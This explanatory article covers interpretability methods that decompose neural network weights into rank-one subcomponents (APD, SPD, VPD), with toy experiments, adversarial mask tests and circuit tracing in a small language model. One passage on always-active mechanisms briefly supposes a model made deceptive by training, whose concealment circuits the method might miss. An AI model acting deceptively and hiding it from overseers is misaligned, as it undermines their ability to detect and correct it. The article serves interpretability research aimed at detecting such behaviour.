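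The two scores alone don't show that a method has split the matrix into its columns. They compare each true column with the best match in any component, so an APD component equal to the whole matrix would score 1 on both. No SPD subcomponent can equal $W$, because all the columns of a rank-one matrix point along the same line and the columns of $W$ do not. Bushnaq and colleagues also plotted the small network's subcomponents, which confirms that each contains one column.

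### The identity matrix and feature splitting

The networks in the last two rows of the table have an extra identity matrix in the hidden layer, which passes on its input unchanged. SPD found two subcomponents for the 2×2 identity and ten for the 10×10 one, the fewest that can add up to each matrix. Nearly all of them should be important on every input. Because an identity matrix can be split in more than one way, only the sum of the subcomponents is a mechanism.

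This tests Braun and colleagues' claim about feature splitting. Suppose a layer applies one linear map to all its inputs. A transcoder can improve its score by using a larger dictionary to represent the map with more specialised features, each active on fewer inputs. According to Braun and colleagues, parameter components cannot split in this way because they would no longer add up to the weights.

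The three features at 120 degrees show what the constraint rules out. A transcoder could give each feature its own unit, which reads and writes along $f_i$. Each input would then need only one unit, whereas the true identity needs two. As parameter components, however, the matrices $f_1f_1^\top$, $f_2f_2^\top$ and $f_3f_3^\top$ add up to 1.5 times the identity, which breaks parameter faithfulness.

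There are two ways to repair the sum, and neither helps. We could multiply each matrix by ⅔, but then the first matrix turns the input $f_1$ into only $\tfrac23 f_1$ and the other two have to supply the rest, so all three are important. Or we could add a filler equal to −½ times the identity. On the input $f_1$, the second and third matrices together contribute $\tfrac12 f_1$ and the filler contributes $-\tfrac12 f_1$. This split fails under random masks, because keeping all three matrices and removing the filler gives $1.5 f_1$ instead of $f_1$.

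The argument is convincing for a linear map whose output is used directly. But how finely a matrix can be split depends on what later layers filter out, so a matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. The decoding matrix $W^\top$, for example, has one for each feature because the ReLU after it removes the interference. Two small identity matrices are also a limited test, and the same researchers later compared how their method and transcoders behave in a language model as the dictionary grows.

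### More functions than neurons

The next network has to compute $y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, but it has only 50 neurons. A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads the outputs. The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the MLP only needs to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. Each input is non-zero 1% of the time.

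The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, which Braun and colleagues called compressed computation. This achieves a lower loss than giving each neuron its own function, which would handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest. The researchers measured each neuron's contribution to function $i$ by multiplying how strongly input $i$ affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects output $i$.

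SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. The subcomponents' neuron contributions closely match those of the original network, and an input with a single active feature makes only the corresponding subcomponent important. SPD split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents, and a single active feature makes many of them important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret all 50 as one mechanism of rank 50.

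This run started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix and could not have found more, which makes the number 100 less impressive. The deeper networks provide a better test. One divides the 50 neurons between two layers, and SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix. The other has 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers, and SPD started with 500 per matrix. In both networks, SPD still found one subcomponent per function in each input matrix.

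In these networks, every function uses neurons in all the MLP layers. Each layer has its own subcomponent for the function, and together these form one cross-layer mechanism. The output matrices again form a single block across all the layers, with rank 50 in one network and 51 in the other.

SPD does not yet find such cross-layer mechanisms by itself. The researchers knew which function each subcomponent belonged to and grouped them accordingly. In a network whose functions are unknown, an algorithm would have to do the grouping, and the paper does not provide one. APD's components can span layers without a grouping step, but APD worked poorly with more than two layers.

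In the deeper networks, the results depend on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions also tend to be slightly larger than the true ones, possibly because of poorly chosen settings.

### Which answer was the true one?

Toy networks are useful for testing decompositions because researchers can compare the results with known mechanisms. But APD and SPD found different mechanisms in the toy network for compressed computation. APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one for each function, while SPD found a single block.

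There is a good argument for the block. Each active feature produces a particular pattern of activity in the 50 neurons, and 100 patterns cannot all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions. A piece of the output matrix that reads one pattern therefore also picks up parts of others. No ReLU follows to remove the excess, so the matrix has the same problem as the identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's answer on a badly chosen $k$.

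However, they also say they were originally unsure which answer was right. SPD's result helped them decide, so it cannot also count as evidence that SPD recovered a known answer. Its agreement with the neuron contributions is better evidence, because those contributions come directly from the original weights.

SPD's decomposition depends on the importance coefficient. When the coefficient was too small, one active feature made many subcomponents of the input matrix important. When it was too large, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per feature, much as it had with APD, and the highest importances fell far below 1.

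The researchers later traced the splitting to a bug. During training, SPD uses a slightly modified hard sigmoid that lets importances fall a little below zero, because a completely flat function would give the small MLPs no gradient to learn from. The researchers had assumed this was harmless. The fall in the highest importances has a separate cause, since a large penalty produces it even in the cancelling pair. This fall can at least serve as a warning, because the reconstruction losses rise at the same time.

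Bushnaq and colleagues suggest further checks for networks whose mechanisms are unknown. The sum of the unmasked subcomponents should perform as well as the original network, and most inputs should have some importances equal to 1. Researchers could also insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether the method recovers it as one block.

A deeper problem is that the compressed computation network benefits from an accident in its design, as Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The 100 random embedding vectors overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, so the residual stream carries a little of every active input to all the other outputs. If $M$ is the matrix of these overlaps, the MLP's best output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - Mx$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

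The network's advantage comes from correcting the overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of the mixing matrix, the improvement over a network that computes only 50 functions grew and shrank with it, and disappeared when they removed the matrix. So the network probably does not compute 100 ReLU functions in superposition, as it had appeared to. Braun and colleagues had suspected something unusual, so they gave the phenomenon its own name. Their network also did the task only roughly, outputting about 1.6 for an input of 1 when the correct answer is 2.

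This does not make the decomposition wrong, because SPD is supposed to describe the network's actual weights, and its subcomponents do use the same neurons in the same proportions. But the label "computes function $i$" came from the task, not from an independent analysis of the network. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that parameter decomposition can separate computations in superposition than it first seemed. The reconstruction networks avoid this difficulty because their columns can be read directly from $W$, but they are also the simplest test.

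APD gave worse results on the only network whose mechanisms the researchers built themselves. Braun and colleagues set its weights by hand so that separate groups of neurons approximate four curves, each switched on by its own input. In an example selected from many runs, APD mostly assigned one curve to each component but mixed up some weights. Small changes in the settings led to very different results. They suspect that hand-set weights may be harder to decompose than trained ones. Bushnaq and colleagues report no test of SPD on this network.

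### Do networks have such mechanisms at all?

All methods of this kind assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms, and that the mechanisms not needed for a given input can be ablated in any combination. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that only experiments can show whether it holds for real networks.

There is some theoretical reason to expect this. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a one-layer MLP that uses superposition to compute the AND of every pair of its input features, up to a small error. Related constructions pack many small networks into a large one. According to Braun and colleagues, the mechanisms in such networks add up in the weights as the assumption requires, apart from a little noise. These constructions show that such networks can exist, but not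 that training produces them. The compressed computation network was meant to be a trained example, so the finding of Bhagat and colleagues weakens this argument too.

Braun and colleagues also tested the assumption on that network, using APD's components. They repeatedly ablated a random half of the components while keeping those for the active inputs, and the output barely changed in most cases. The exceptions came from components that partly handled a second function. The error was much larger when the ablated half included the components for the active inputs.

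Mechanisms that a network uses on every input are harder to separate. If a language model runs two procedures on every token, both are always important, so minimality doesn't favor separating them, and any other split of their sum into the same number of pieces would work equally well. This is harmless for an identity matrix, which is a single operation. It would be a serious limitation if the most interesting parts of a model, such as general reasoning, were active nearly all the time.

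SPD also has difficulty with computations that span layers. It needs one subcomponent for a computation performed in a single matrix, but at least three if the same computation is spread over three matrices. The importance loss therefore favours mechanisms that stay in one layer, even though the layers are part of the architecture and not of the algorithm the network has learned. A related weakness is that each small MLP receives only what its own subcomponent reads, while whether that subcomponent can be ablated may depend on what happens in later layers. If so, SPD will keep some subcomponents that it could have removed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest giving the MLPs input from more of the network.

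Finally, random masks are a weak test of whether subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of zero, and half of them add 0.01 to the output while the other half subtract 0.01. With random masks the errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.03. But keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 0.5. Random sampling would almost never produce this combination, so SPD could accept the subcomponents as unimportant. The method's 2026 successor, which the researchers applied to a language model, therefore searches for the masks that do the most damage.

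## Decomposing the parameters of a small language model

Researchers first tried SPD on toy networks that have no attention layers and process one input at a time. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

Attention makes causal importance harder to predict. In the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what comes after "manager". But SPD predicts a subcomponent's importance from what that subcomponent reads at a single position, where the two occurrences of "bank" can look the same. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer so that the prediction can use the rest of the text.

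### An induction head and two sports facts

The first model had two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It received 64 tokens, including a special token that appeared once at a random position and again at the end. Its task was to predict the token that had followed the special token the first time. In the first layer, the position after the special token attends to it and stores the information that the previous token was the special one. In the second layer, the last position attends to the position with this information and copies the identity of the token there. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head.

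SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. It kept one in each query matrix, each key matrix and the first value matrix, and these were important mainly at the positions where the two steps need them. It kept 11 in the second value matrix, with about five important at once. Christensen and Smith think this is because the model has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, and a rank-one subcomponent passes on only a single number.

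The decomposed model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed noticeably, with a divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, since most positions in the first layer don't affect the answer. Still, it shows that two models can produce nearly the same outputs while differing internally.

The second experiment decomposed layers of GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD can use spare subcomponents in the last layer to write "golf" directly and treat nearly everything else as unimportant. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith added losses computed with only a random subset of the layers replaced at a time, so that the decomposition can't rely on any particular layer.

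Ninety-six subcomponents were active. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only on parts of "Kobe Bryant" and one only on "Woods". Removing these subcomponents' directions from GPT-2's own weights made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. So the directions matter for these two facts. Whether GPT-2 stores each fact as a separate piece is less clear, because a decomposition based on two sentences can't show what else the same weights do.

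### Why random masks are too weak

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model with a new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, led the project. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances but no longer relies on random masks alone.

In the earlier example, 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add or subtract 0.01. Random masks typically cause an error of about 0.03, but an adversary who keeps only the subcomponents that add causes an error of 0.5.

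The problem also arises in practice. After training without an adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues found masks that made the output worse than random, even though the masks removed only subcomponents with low importance.

However, a completely free adversary would be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, many circuits are idle on any given input, and each adds a little noise to the output. The 100 subcomponents in the example could be idle circuits, in which case we would want to call them unimportant.

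To separate noise from a real flaw, we can check whether the same masks cause large errors on many inputs. If the signs of the 100 contributions change at random from one input to the next, a mask that causes an error of 0.5 on one input typically causes an error of only about 0.05 on another. If the same 50 subcomponents are positive on every input, the same mask causes an error of 0.5 every time. The second case is the one that matters for editing a model, because someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, chooses one set of subcomponents to ablate and then uses the edited model on all kinds of text.

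### Searching for harmful masks

As in SPD, each mask is $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is the subcomponent's importance and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. The adversary can change only $r$, so it cannot touch a subcomponent with an importance of 1. It searches by gradient ascent:

1. Run the model with the current masks and measure how far its predictions diverge from the original model's.
2. Move every $r$ a small step in the direction that increases the divergence.
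3. Set any $r$ that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit, and repeat.

A thorough search on every batch would take too long, so during training the adversary makes only three updates per batch and carries its values of $r$ over to the next. Each token position has its own values, but the text at that position changes with every batch, which limits how closely the adversary can adapt to one text. Meanwhile, training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the damage.

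The decomposition might learn to trap such an adversary in a poor solution instead of becoming robust. To evaluate it, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on each batch, take more steps, and make the adversary use the same masks for all texts in the batch.

VPD also keeps a loss with random masks, weighted equally with the adversarial loss. The random-mask loss stops training from stalling early on and from sacrificing average performance to improve the worst case. SPD had another loss that masked one matrix at a time, which required a separate run of the model for each matrix. VPD instead masks a random selection of matrices, from one to all of them, in a single run.

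### Subcomponents with two jobs

Rank-one matrices that share a reading direction add up to another rank-one matrix, since $u_1v^\top + u_2v^\top = (u_1+u_2)\,v^\top$. The same is true if they share a writing direction. A single subcomponent can therefore contain several unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 circuits would merge into eight subcomponents in this way. In their language models, they also saw subcomponents that seemed to have one function when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

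The importance loss does nothing to separate such jobs. If each job is needed on 1,000 tokens and never on the same token, a combined subcomponent is important on 2,000 tokens, and two separate ones are important on 1,000 each. The total is 2,000 either way. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens. For a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l\,\log_2\!\big(1+s_c^l\big), \qquad s_c^l = \sum_{b,t}\big|g_{b,t,c}^l\big|^p,$$

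where $s_c^l$ is roughly the number of tokens on which subcomponent $c$ of matrix $l$ is important. Leaving out the factor $1/BT$, the combined subcomponent costs $2{,}000 \times \log_2 2{,}001 \approx 21{,}900$, while the two separate ones cost about 19,900 together. Splitting a subcomponent with only one job would still double the cost, as it does in SPD.

There is also a theoretical argument for the logarithm. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more tokens, so the subcomponent must be described more precisely, and the number of extra bits this takes grows with the logarithm of its frequency. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this form largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one.

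### The leftover component and the importance network

Subcomponents found by gradient descent never add up exactly to the original matrix. VPD assigns the difference to a leftover component, one for each matrix:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l\,V_c^{l\top}$$

This guarantees parameter faithfulness. However, the leftover can have any rank, so it could hide real computation, like the filler component in the cheating decomposition described earlier. VPD therefore fixes the leftover's importance at zero, so the random and adversarial masks can remove any part of it. A further loss keeps the leftover small, and by the end of training its typical size was about 0.0015 per weight.

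The complete loss, with the coefficients for the language model, is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The exponent $p$ in the importance and frequency losses falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the importance loss when $p = 2$ but 0.40 when $p = 0.4$, so pushing small importances all the way to zero reduces the loss more late in training. Starting with a high $p$ makes the early stages easier to optimise.

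A single transformer now predicts all the importances, replacing SPD's separate MLPs. For each token, it takes the inputs to all 24 of the model's decomposed matrices, a total of 27,648 numbers. This addresses a weakness of SPD, whose MLPs received only what their own subcomponent read. The transformer can also use information from later tokens, which is necessary because what an attention layer extracts from one token may matter only if a later token attends to it.

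Going by its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. A network this large might find importances that give the right output for the wrong reasons. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it is trivial to get a nearly perfect match if training uses the importances themselves as masks, as Christensen and Smith did for one of their losses. VPD instead uses each importance only as the lower limit of a mask, and chooses the mask's value above that limit either at random or adversarially.

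### What the decomposition contains

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on a subset of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The decomposition covers 28 million of these parameters, in 24 matrices. Each layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, since the MLP has no gate. The decomposition leaves out the other parameters, about 39 million, which are in a single matrix shared by the embedding and unembedding.

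| Layer | Subcomponents available | In use | Important per token, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as in use if its average importance is above one millionth. Nearly three quarters of the available subcomponents are not in use, which suggests that the limit on their number did not constrain the method. In the toy network for compressed computation, by contrast, SPD found exactly as many pieces in the input matrix as it was allowed.

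About 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, or 2%, are important on a typical token. Each subcomponent has at most 3,840 numbers, so these 205 contain at most 0.8 million, compared with 28 million weights in the matrices. The important subcomponents change from token to token, so 0.8 million is the most one would have to examine to explain a typical prediction. Explaining the whole model would involve all 9,972 subcomponents.

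### How well the masked model predicts text

If 205 subcomponents are enough for a typical token, the model should still work when only those remain. The next table gives the loss on new text for several ways of masking. All rows except the first omit the leftover components.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
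| Random masks between the importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7% on average (a geometric mean). The average is 5.3% at a loss of 2.94 and 4.9% at 3.02. The masked model is clearly worse than the original but still works as a language model.

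The last column shows how far into training the original model had the same loss. For example, keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0.5 gives the loss that the original model reached after 8% of its training. The percentages fall quickly because most of the improvement in loss comes early in training, so even a 0.01 increase in loss is equivalent to losing the last 18% of the training compute.

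These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the original model still had a high learning rate after 8% of its training, and a model trained on a schedule of that length would probably have reached a lower loss. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaces all the layers at once, but the comparison assumes that both models were trained with similar compute efficiency.

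The result for all subcomponents shows that little of the model's ability is in the leftovers. Removing the subcomponents called unimportant raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they do contribute to the model's predictions. Random masks do less harm because on average they leave half of each of these subcomponents in place. Dropping the subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss.

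The loss also understates how much the predictions change, because a masked model can differ from the original without being much worse at predicting the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change more directly. It is zero if two models make the same predictions, and grows as the masked model gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the original. With random masks on a random selection of the matrices, the divergence was 0.24, while the random masks in the table raised the loss by only 0.13.

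### What happens under stronger attack

The divergence is much larger when an adversary chooses the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a batch of 128 texts and varied how many steps the adversary's search could take.

| Steps of the search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 steps, the tokens that the original model predicts have on average a bit less than half their original probability, and the text that the masked model generates still makes some sense. After 160 steps, its predictions are useless. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence below 10.8, so the masked model's divergence of 25 means that it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.

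The decomposition therefore does not meet its own definition of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the output to survive every combination of ablations of unimportant subcomponents. Some combinations destroy the output on a whole batch of texts. The figures do support the claim that a small set of subcomponents accounts for much of the model's prediction on ordinary text, and that the result usually survives random changes to the others. They don't support the stronger claim that the network isn't using the others. They also don't measure whether the individual subcomponents make sense to a person, which requires separate tests.

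Noise may explain part of the collapse, but probably not all of it. The adversary had to use the same masks on all 128 texts, so it could not tailor them to a single input. But it could adjust tens of thousands of numbers to fit 65,536 tokens, so it could have adapted to this batch. Applying the masks to new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic.

### How much fragility is acceptable

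Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable, but they don't regard complete robustness as the goal. They want robustness mainly so that explanations of single predictions can be combined. Suppose the subcomponents in a set $S_1$ explain the model's output on one text, and those in $S_2$ explain it on another. A model with all the subcomponents in either set should then work on both texts:

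$$f(x_1|S_1) \approx f(x_1|S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2|S_2) \approx f(x_2|S_1 \cup S_2)$$

If this holds for more and more texts, researchers can build up from explaining single predictions to explaining a kind of text, such as code with brackets, and eventually the whole model. Otherwise, each explanation applies only to its own text. The researchers say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to build on in this way.

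They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical test, they propose that a decomposition is good enough if the ablations people actually want to make are unlikely to be harmful. They accept that idle circuits are involved in the output to some extent, but argue that leaving them out makes the description much shorter and reduces accuracy only in extremely rare cases.

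This practical standard is reasonable for someone who edits a model and then tests it. It's less reassuring for someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, because the rare cases may be the ones that matter. They also both have to check the standard separately for each kind of ablation, since good results with random masks don't guarantee good results with masks chosen for a purpose. An obvious first check would be to combine the important subcomponents from many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the adversary at such combinations to make its search more effective.

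### Mechanisms that are active on most tokens

In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that VPD depends on each part of the model affecting only a few tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. For example, the circuits for a deceptive character who tries not to get caught might rarely be active on pretraining text, but could be active much of the time if later training made the model itself deceptive.

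One of the researchers replied that VPD does find parts that are in constant use. The model's attention to the previous token depends mainly on one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. The researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if all of them were used on every token. If the model uses only some of the circuits on some tokens, separating them should lower the training loss, but it is unknown whether the optimisation would succeed in doing so.

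A simple calculation shows how this incentive fades. Suppose two rank-one mechanisms are each needed on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently of each other. The correct split requires $2p$ subcomponents per token on average. Alternatively, the method could split the same weights into two mixtures of the mechanisms, both of which are needed whenever either mechanism is. That requires $2(2p - p^2)$. If each mechanism is needed on 1% of tokens, the correct split uses about half as many subcomponents as the mixtures. The saving falls to a third at 50%, 9% at 90% and 1% at 99%. (The frequency penalty, which the calculation leaves out, changes these numbers somewhat.)

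So the two attention subcomponents answer only part of the objection. They show that VPD can isolate a mechanism that is nearly always active when its matrix contains few others like it. The data used for the decomposition also matter, because a circuit that is rare in pretraining text may be common in a finished assistant's conversations.

### Grouping subcomponents and scaling up

Mechanisms that span several matrices have to be assembled from subcomponents. SPD had no algorithm for this step. VPD adds one based on the description length from the earlier work on APD. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random among the merges that save the most bits. It keeps the grouping reached when further merging no longer saves bits.

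With about 10,000 groups and a penalty of 8 bits per rank-one piece, two equally common subcomponents would merge if each is important on more than about 55% of the tokens where the other is. The algorithm compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss an induction head, whose query and key work at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not carefully tune this penalty, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were understandable on their own.

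Grouping subcomponents only after training also makes the adversary stricter than it needs to be. If two subcomponents belong to one rank-two mechanism, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, even though there is no reason to ablate half a mechanism. The researchers don't know how much this matters, but suggest grouping subcomponents during training.

They think the importance network could be improved too. It treats most subcomponents as either needed or not, although their effects range from large to tiny. A better network might rank them, so the same decomposition could give a short, rough explanation of a prediction or a longer, more accurate one. A more basic limitation is that VPD minimises the description of the weights in use, which is only a proxy for the description of the computation. The researchers know of no good general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation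 is.

The model is also tiny by current standards. When they released the work, the researchers considered the approach more or less ready for models people care about, but the amount of computation required will be an obstacle. VPD processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model. But the importance network is eight times as large as the model, so training it alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the model, counting parameters times tokens. The runs for the adversary add to that.

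Larger models will probably need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more steps in the adversarial search. Each new model also requires retuning, especially of the learning rates and the importance coefficient. If the coefficient is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published VPD decomposition of a larger language model.

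## Tracing and editing computations with parameter components

VPD splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into about 10,000 rank-one subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues used these to trace how the model makes particular predictions, starting with attention. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, which can be misleading if several heads share a computation. A subcomponent is part of a weight matrix for the whole layer, so it can cover several heads.

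### Pairs of query and key subcomponents

Each attention layer has six heads, and each head computes a score for every pair of tokens. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at the current token and $x_s$ at an earlier one, the score in head $h$ comes from the product of the query and key matrices. Writing both matrices as sums of subcomponents gives

$$x_t^\top W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h\, x_s \approx \sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(U_c^h\cdot U_{c'}^h\big)\,(V_{c'}\cdot x_s),$$

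where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two subcomponents read the two tokens. The middle factor depends only on weights. Each $U$ has 768 entries, 128 for each head, and $U^h$ is the part for head $h$. The second layer has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, so each score is a sum of 720 terms.

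The middle factor nearly measures how strongly two subcomponents interact, but it needs three corrections. Doubling $V_c$ and halving $U_c$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged, so Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each $U$ by the length of its $V$. The model also encodes position by rotating queries and keys, as Llama does, so a rotation $R_\tau$ that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens goes between the two vectors. Finally, some subcomponents have mostly negative readings on the tokens where they matter. Each vector therefore gets a sign $s$, the sign of its subcomponent's average reading on those tokens. The result is the static interaction strength:

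$$S(c,c',\tau,h) = \big(s_c\,\|V_c\|\,U_c^h\big)^\top R_\tau\,\big(s_{c'}\,\|V_{c'}\|\,U_{c'}^h\big)$$

Only the signs come from data.

A two-dimensional example shows how fixed weights can favour the previous token. Suppose the query vector is $(1,0)$, the key vector is $(0.71,-0.71)$, and each step back in the text rotates the key by 45 degrees. The strength, which is the dot product of the two vectors, is 0.71 at the current token, 1 at the previous token, 0 three tokens back and −1 five tokens back. It returns to 1 nine tokens back, but a real head rotates many pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so such returns largely cancel.

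### Attention to the previous token

One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others put a substantial share there. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are the largest in the layer's query and key matrices, and they are the two that are important on nearly every token. In several heads, their interaction is strong for the most recent tokens and weak or negative for tokens further back.

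Ablations support this reading of the weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and it did so in every head that had attended strongly to them. Subtracting just the term for 316 and 329 from the attention scores had the same effect.

Query 316 also interacts with key 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction is strongest at longer distances, and its range varies by head. It directs attention to the last syntactic boundary, which should help the model with tasks such as closing brackets.

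Every query and key subcomponent in this layer spans more than one head. This is weak evidence that the heads share a computation, partly because VPD would tend to produce subcomponents that span heads anyway. If two heads need the same reading direction on every token, one rank-one subcomponent can serve both heads, and the importance loss is lower for one subcomponent than for two. The ablations show that subcomponent 316 matters in several heads, but they don't show that those heads depend on one another.

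The heads may carry different information from the same recent tokens. Each head can copy only 128 dimensions of the residual stream, and these heads seem to read from largely separate parts of it. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak, because the overlaps are close to what they would expect from random matrices.

### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

Query 308 reads strongly from linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually causally important only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here", not in phrases like "she is". The expansion into pairs explains why. A query subcomponent affects the output only through attention, so a strong reading has little effect unless a matching key subcomponent also reads strongly at an earlier token.

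Two key subcomponents interact strongly with query 308. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". These interactions make the verb attend back to those words. They are strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent in the other four, so this detector is much less spread out across heads than attention to the previous token.

The two pairs partly overlap. In "make it probable", only the pair with key 218 detects "it". One value subcomponent, which responds to "there", "where" and "here", tends to be important together with key 485 but not with key 218. The detector is also crude, since a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the detector helps because "it is" and "there is" lead to different continuations, but they did not trace how later layers use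 its output.

### Attributions between subcomponents

To follow a prediction through several layers, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how much each subcomponent directly affects each later one. If $a_c = V_c \cdot x$ is the reading of subcomponent $c$ and $g_c$ is its causal importance, the attribution from $c'$ to $c$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

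The star means that the derivative ignores paths through other subcomponents. For example, suppose $a_B = 2a_A$ and $a_C = 3a_A + 4a_B$. The full derivative of $a_C$ with respect to $a_A$ is 11, but the starred derivative is 3. If $a_A = 0.5$ and both importances are 1, the attribution from A to C is 1.5 and the attribution from B to C is 4.

These numbers describe only one prompt. They are also computed from gradients, so, like APD's estimates, they are too low where a softmax is saturated. An attribution graph can't replace the model, because it shows how strongly one subcomponent affected another but not the function that connects them.

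A short prompt can still involve hundreds of subcomponents, so the researchers learn new importances for a single prediction. They keep the subcomponents fixed and look for the smallest set that gives the correct token a high probability. One version uses random and adversarial masks to vary everything outside the set, while the other uses the importances themselves as masks, without an adversary.

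### The princess and her crown

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph pruned against an adversary has 150 subcomponents. The two strongest attributions, traced back from "her", lead to two pathways.

One pathway carries gender information from the embedding of "princess" through two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP. The second is polysemantic and is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, some of them scientific. In the fourth layer's attention, a value subcomponent then reads the information at "princess" and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". The query and key subcomponents are important on almost every token, so the model seems to use general attention to the previous token here rather than a special mechanism for pronouns. Removing the output subcomponent from the original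 model changes its top prediction to "his".

The other pathway starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the first layer's MLP that respond to verbs feed two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP, which raise the probability of a pronoun. The first of these two depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown". This graph has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the princess graph's 150 reappear in it at the same positions. These include the verb pathway but not the pathway for female gender. The researchers describe the verb pathway as promoting object pronouns, but that label may be too narrow, since "his" is a possessive here and the pathway still matters.

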